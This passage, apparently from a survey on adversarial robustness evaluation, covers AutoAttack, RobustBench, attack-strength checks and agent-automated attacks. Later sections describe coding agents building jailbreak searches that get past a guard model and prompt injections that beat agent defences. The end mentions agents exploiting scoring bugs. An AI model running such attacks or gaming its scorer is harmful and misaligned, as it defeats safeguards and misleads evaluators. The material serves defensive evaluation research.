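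The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that causes an error, as C&W does. It treats the decision boundary as flat near the current image. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It makes random changes and keeps those that bring the model closer to an error, for up to 5,000 queries.

The table gives accuracies on CIFAR-10 at about 8/255 for four of the defences that Croce and Hein tested. These defences come from Mądry, Atzmon, Pang and Xiao and their respective colleagues.

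| Defence | Original paper | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Atzmon | 43.17% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% |
| Pang | 31.4% | 89.48% | 0% | 0% | 35.82% | 0% |
| Xiao | 52.4% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

An evaluator who had used only the cross-entropy attack would have thought Pang's defence almost perfect. FAB had no effect on Xiao's defence. The DLR attack was the most reliable, never more than 12 points worse than the best single attack on any model.

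Across 49 models without randomness, AutoAttack measured lower accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one, and the difference was more than 10 points for 13 models. For the one exception, its result was within 0.03 points of that from an attack with 180 restarts, which needed much more computation. Because AutoAttack's settings never change, designers who use it cannot attack their own defence less thoroughly than its rivals, even by accident, and the results are easier to compare than those from the original papers.

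For randomised defences, Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients per step and dropped FAB from their suite, because its images lie so close to the boundary that a little noise can make them fail. This version of the suite lowered the accuracy of ME-Net, a defence that deletes and refills pixels, from a reported 52.8% to 26.3% with adversarial training and from 40.8% to 18.2% without it. Tramèr and colleagues had measured 32% and 15% with an attack designed for ME-Net, so the fixed suite did about as well here.

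Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack.

### RobustBench and the defences it leaves out

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack. Bunzel calls it the most widely used standard benchmark of its kind. The maintainers run AutoAttack independently of a model's designers and also list the lowest accuracy anyone has measured with another attack. For the three highest-ranked CIFAR-10 models in 2021, other attacks reduced accuracy by at most 0.06 points more than AutoAttack did.

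That close agreement depends partly on which defences RobustBench accepts. It excludes three kinds:

- Classifiers whose gradients are generally zero, such as those that round their inputs. BPDA can work against them, but someone has to choose a stand-in for each defence.
- Randomised classifiers. Averaging gradients is not always enough, and even the definition of robust accuracy changes when the answer varies between runs.
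- Classifiers that run an optimisation loop on each input, as Defense-GAN does. Following the gradient through the loop is difficult or very expensive.

Croce and colleagues argue that these kinds of defence often make gradient attacks harder without adding much robustness, and that no standard test had been shown to work on all of them. They preferred a reliable leaderboard to one open to every defence, and planned to relax the rules if such a test appeared.

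RobustBench's rules exclude most defences built from several networks. Majority votes are excluded because their gradients are zero almost everywhere, and most diffusion purifiers because they are randomised. RobustBench also defines a classifier as a function that gives each class a score, so a detector has no way to reject an image. Ensembles that average their members' outputs are the main exception.

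Designers run AutoAttack on excluded defences anyway, and the results can be far too high, as they were for DiffPure and "Ensemble everything everywhere".

AutoAttack also warns that a defence that meets the rules may be masking its gradients if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks have finished. Xiao's defence prompted this check. Its accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40% when Croce and colleagues restarted Square Attack 30 times instead of running it once.

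### Was the attack strong enough?

One simple check in the guidelines that Carlini and colleagues published in 2019 is to remove the perturbation limit. Any sound attack should then succeed every time. This applies to defences with any number of networks, because an unlimited attacker could replace a photograph of a cat with a clean photograph of a ship that the detector accepts and the classifier labels correctly. The ensemble by Verma and Swami failed a version of this check. Passing the check proves less than failing it, because an attack that easily finds very large changes may still miss small ones.

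The other check is to run the attack for longer. If accuracy keeps falling, the first run was too short. But accuracy can level off before the attack has found the worst image. Croce and Hein found that PGD with a fixed step size usually stops improving after a few steps, at a lower loss than APGD reaches. The evaluator therefore has to vary the step size as well as the number of steps.

In 2022, Pintor and colleagues turned several such checks into automatic indicators of attack failure. The indicators detect missing gradients, predictions that change from run to run, and a loss that is still improving when the attack stops. They also detect when an attack produces a successful image but returns a later, unsuccessful one, and when its images fool a substitute model but not the real defence. This last problem is the typical failure when images are built on a badly chosen reduced pipeline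 and then transferred to the full defence.

*Auto-ART* (2026) reports that its automatic check for gradient masking caught 11 of 12 defence configurations known to have it. With only 12 cases, the true detection rate could be as low as 64%. Checks also depend on correct attack code. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) warn that many robustness tests use unverified implementations, mismatched models and unequal amounts of computation.

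### Planting an adversarial example

The checks above look for signs of failure. The stricter check that Zimmermann and colleagues proposed in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) instead has a known right answer. It works as follows:

1. Take a clean image and draw many random variations of it that lie well inside the perturbation budget. Draw at least one more at the very edge of the budget.
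2. Keep the defended network as it is, except for its last layer. Replace that with a new layer that chooses between two classes, A and B.
3. Train only the new layer, so that it puts the clean image and the inner variations in class A and the edge image in class B. If it succeeds, the edge image is an adversarial example for the new classifier.
4. Run the attack from the clean image without revealing where the edge image is. The attack succeeds if it finds any image within the budget that the classifier puts in class B.
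5. Repeat this for many clean images. A sound attack should succeed almost every time, and random guessing should not.

An attack that fails this test can miss adversarial examples that certainly exist. Passing is weaker evidence, because the planted examples may be easier to find than the real ones.

The test can be extended to several networks, but each kind of defence raises a different problem. For an ensemble that votes, the evaluator can give every member a new last layer trained on the same images. The planted image then fools all the members at once, but the real ensemble may have no such image, and finding one is the hard part of the attack. For a defence with a detector, the evaluator must plant an image that the detector accepts, or the test covers only the classifier.

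Purifiers make the test even harder to build. If a purifier turns the edge image and the inner variations into nearly the same picture, the new layer can't separate them and the evaluator can't build the test. If the purifier adds random noise, the planted image may be classified as B on one run and A on the next, so the evaluator would have to confirm that it is classified as B on nearly every run before using it. The test would be easy to build without the purifier, but it would then check the attack on a reduced pipeline.

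### Adaptive AutoAttack

In *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021), Yao, Bielik and colleagues automated part of the work of adapting an attack. They noticed that hand-made attacks mostly reuse the same parts, so their tool, Adaptive AutoAttack, searches through combinations of those parts. The search covers eight basic attacks, including C&W, PGD and Square Attack, along with their settings and several loss functions.

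The tool first changes the network by trying to remove each operation whose input and output have the same size, and by trying three differentiable stand-ins for the backward pass: the identity function and two small networks trained to imitate the real operation. Each attack runs on the changed network, but the tool checks every finished image on the original defence, so the successes are real. This is transfer testing or approximate-gradient testing.

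Next, the tool tries 64 attacks on 100 images, keeps the best quarter of the attacks, doubles the number of images and repeats until one attack is left. It then looks for a second attack that works on the images the first attack failed on, and then a third.

Yao and colleagues found attacks for 24 defences. On ten of the defences, these attacks broke between 3.0% and 50.8% more of the images than AutoAttack did, and on the rest they broke roughly as many. The table gives some of the accuracies on CIFAR-10.

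| Defence | AutoAttack | Adaptive AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Stutz's detector, three attacks | 77.64% | 39.54% |
| Stutz's detector, eight attacks | 77.64% | 26.87% |
| Metzen's detector | 6.17% | 3.04% |
| Hu's detector | 6.25% | 3.07% |
| JPEG and a distorted output on a weak network | 15.27% | 5.24% |

The two largest gains needed extra computation. The largest, 50.8%, came from running eight attacks in sequence instead of three. The second largest, 47.2%, came from allowing each attack 30 seconds per image. With the standard time limit, the gain on the same defence was only 1.4%.

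In the last row of the table, AutoAttack made the two added components appear to contribute about 10 percentage points beyond the weak network's own accuracy of 5.16%. Adaptive AutoAttack removed the function that distorted the output, and this apparent contribution almost disappeared.

Trying several stand-ins was useful because none was always best. Against thermometer encoding, the attack cut accuracy to 18.5% with the identity and to 3.7% with the larger of the two small networks. Against a JPEG-based defence, the identity worked better, cutting accuracy to 9.6% compared with 14.9% for the network. Yao and colleagues suggest that the trained stand-ins had overfitted to limited data.

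The search did not always match a human expert. Against Hu's detector, Tramèr and colleagues had reached 0% by blending images, which the tool could not do. The tool found that a relatively weak version of PGD often got past the detector because this version did not make the classifier overconfident. Against Stutz's detector, the eight attacks did better than the designers' own best attack, which had left 31.6%.

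The tool suits some combined defences better than others. It can try removing a purifier, because a purifier takes in an image and returns one of the same size. It cannot simply remove a vote, which turns several sets of scores into one answer, and it does not try replacing the vote with an average. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the tool can only search among the parts that people have put into it.

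### Agents that break published defences

A language-model agent can write code instead of choosing from a list. AutoAdvExBench, the benchmark of published image defences described earlier, measures how well agents do this. It contains 51 defence implementations that Carlini and colleagues could run, and 24 simplified versions from a course on evaluating robustness.

The agent receives a defence's code, its paper, a perturbation limit and 1,000 images, and must return altered images within the limit. A separate check measures the defence's accuracy on them. The agent works in four stages, which follow the way a person would attack the defence:

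1. Make the defence run as one function from an image to class scores.
2. Make that function differentiable.
3. Attack it with a single gradient step.
4. Extend this to an attack with many steps.

The best agent in the first version of the study, built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got through these stages on 31, 22, 13 and 11 of the 51 original implementations. Half of its 40 failures came before it had a usable function to attack. Many defences process the input with complicated operations in ordinary Python code, which the agent struggled to convert. In one case, it tried to make the defence differentiable by inventing a gradient that returned the sum of the pixels. None of the agents broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library.

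The table shows the share of defences whose accuracy fell below half their accuracy on clean images. The last two rows are from the version Carlini and colleagues published in July 2025.

| Agent | Simplified code | Original code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Several agents combined | 87% | 37% |

The first version gives two figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the original code, 6 and 9 of 51. By either figure, it did much worse than Opus 4 on the original code, though about as well on the simplified code, so success on simplified code is a poor guide to success on research code. Some published attacks on these defences may have been in the models' training data, but giving an agent the relevant attack paper did not significantly help it.

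These scores are well over a year old, and current agents would probably break considerably more than 37%.

### Can adaptive attacks be automated?

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks cannot be automated and always need careful tuning to the defence. Adaptive attacks still seem to need this tuning, but software now does much of it.

*Claudini* (2026) gave coding agents a library of 33 existing attacks on language models and asked them to write better ones. Each attack searches for a short string of tokens that forces a chosen output. The agents repeatedly wrote a new search algorithm, tested it within a fixed computing budget and studied the result. One target was an OpenAI guard model designed to screen requests. On 40 harmful requests not used in development, the best existing attack got past the guard 47.5% of the time, and the best attacks from two separate runs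 with Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 75% and 80% of the time.

The agents also developed attacks by making small, unrelated models output random strings. One of these attacks succeeded on every test against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection, compared with 82% for the best existing method after automatic tuning. The agent had never worked on that model or task.

Most of the progress came from recombining and tuning parts of known attacks, and new ideas were rare. Opus 4.6 reduced its loss on one model to 0.12 when it started with all 33 attacks in the library, but only to 2.12 when it started with one of them, even with internet access. The agents therefore still depended on earlier human work, as Tramèr's own attacks did.

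The guard result of 80% also covers only one component of the defence. It does not measure whether a string that gets past the guard leaves the request effective against the model behind it, which an attack on the whole defence requires.

Other studies attack a defence together with the agent it protects. *AutoDojo* (2026) generates prompt injections for each of ten defences. Five of the defences had stopped nearly all fixed attacks on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, but the generated attacks got through all five except Progent. Defences that restrict the whole system generally resisted the attacks better than the others. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (November 2026) also refines its attacks separately for each defence, using the defence's explanations or the agent's behaviour as feedback.

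By late 2026, it had become possible to automate some adaptive attacks. There is less evidence that this works against image defences with several networks, because AutoAdvExBench does not report its results by type of defence. People also still contribute to attacks. Nasr and colleagues used human-guided exploration as well as gradient search, random search and reinforcement learning to break the twelve defences they tested.

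### What people still have to decide

An automatic attack needs a threat model, which defines what the attacker may change and by how much. RobustBench fixes one budget, or maximum change, for each norm, but the ranking of two defences can reverse as the budget grows. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) therefore finds the smallest change to each image that causes an error, and ranks defences over the whole range of budgets. This method still requires choosing a norm. On ten RobustBench models, *Auto-ART* measured an average worst-case gap of 23.5 points across norms.

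Attack software should not be free to change the threat model during a test. *ARMOR* (Lee, Korgialas and colleagues, 2026) used language models to tune and blend C&W with two other attacks against detectors of fake images. If the search stalls, the system can raise its own perturbation limit and accept lower image quality, up to a set maximum. This is reasonable for an attacker who wants any convincing fake, but in a robustness test it could make a defence look weaker merely because the attack was allowed larger changes.

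Evaluators also have to define a successful attack. AutoAdvExBench counts a defence as broken if its accuracy under attack falls below half of its accuracy on clean inputs, so a fall from 90% to 46% does not count. Carlini and colleagues nevertheless recommend reporting the full range of accuracies. For web agents whose defence can raise an alarm, *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* counts an attack only if the harmful action happens before the first alarm. If an attack search also counted harmful actions after the alarm, it would produce many attacks that a real operator could have stopped.

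A search that gets credit for every success may also exploit mistakes in the test itself. *Claudini* lets a person step in if an agent starts to do this. An automatic search could find and use a bug like the one in the first attack on "Ensemble everything everywhere". The agent should therefore have no control over the program that scores the images.
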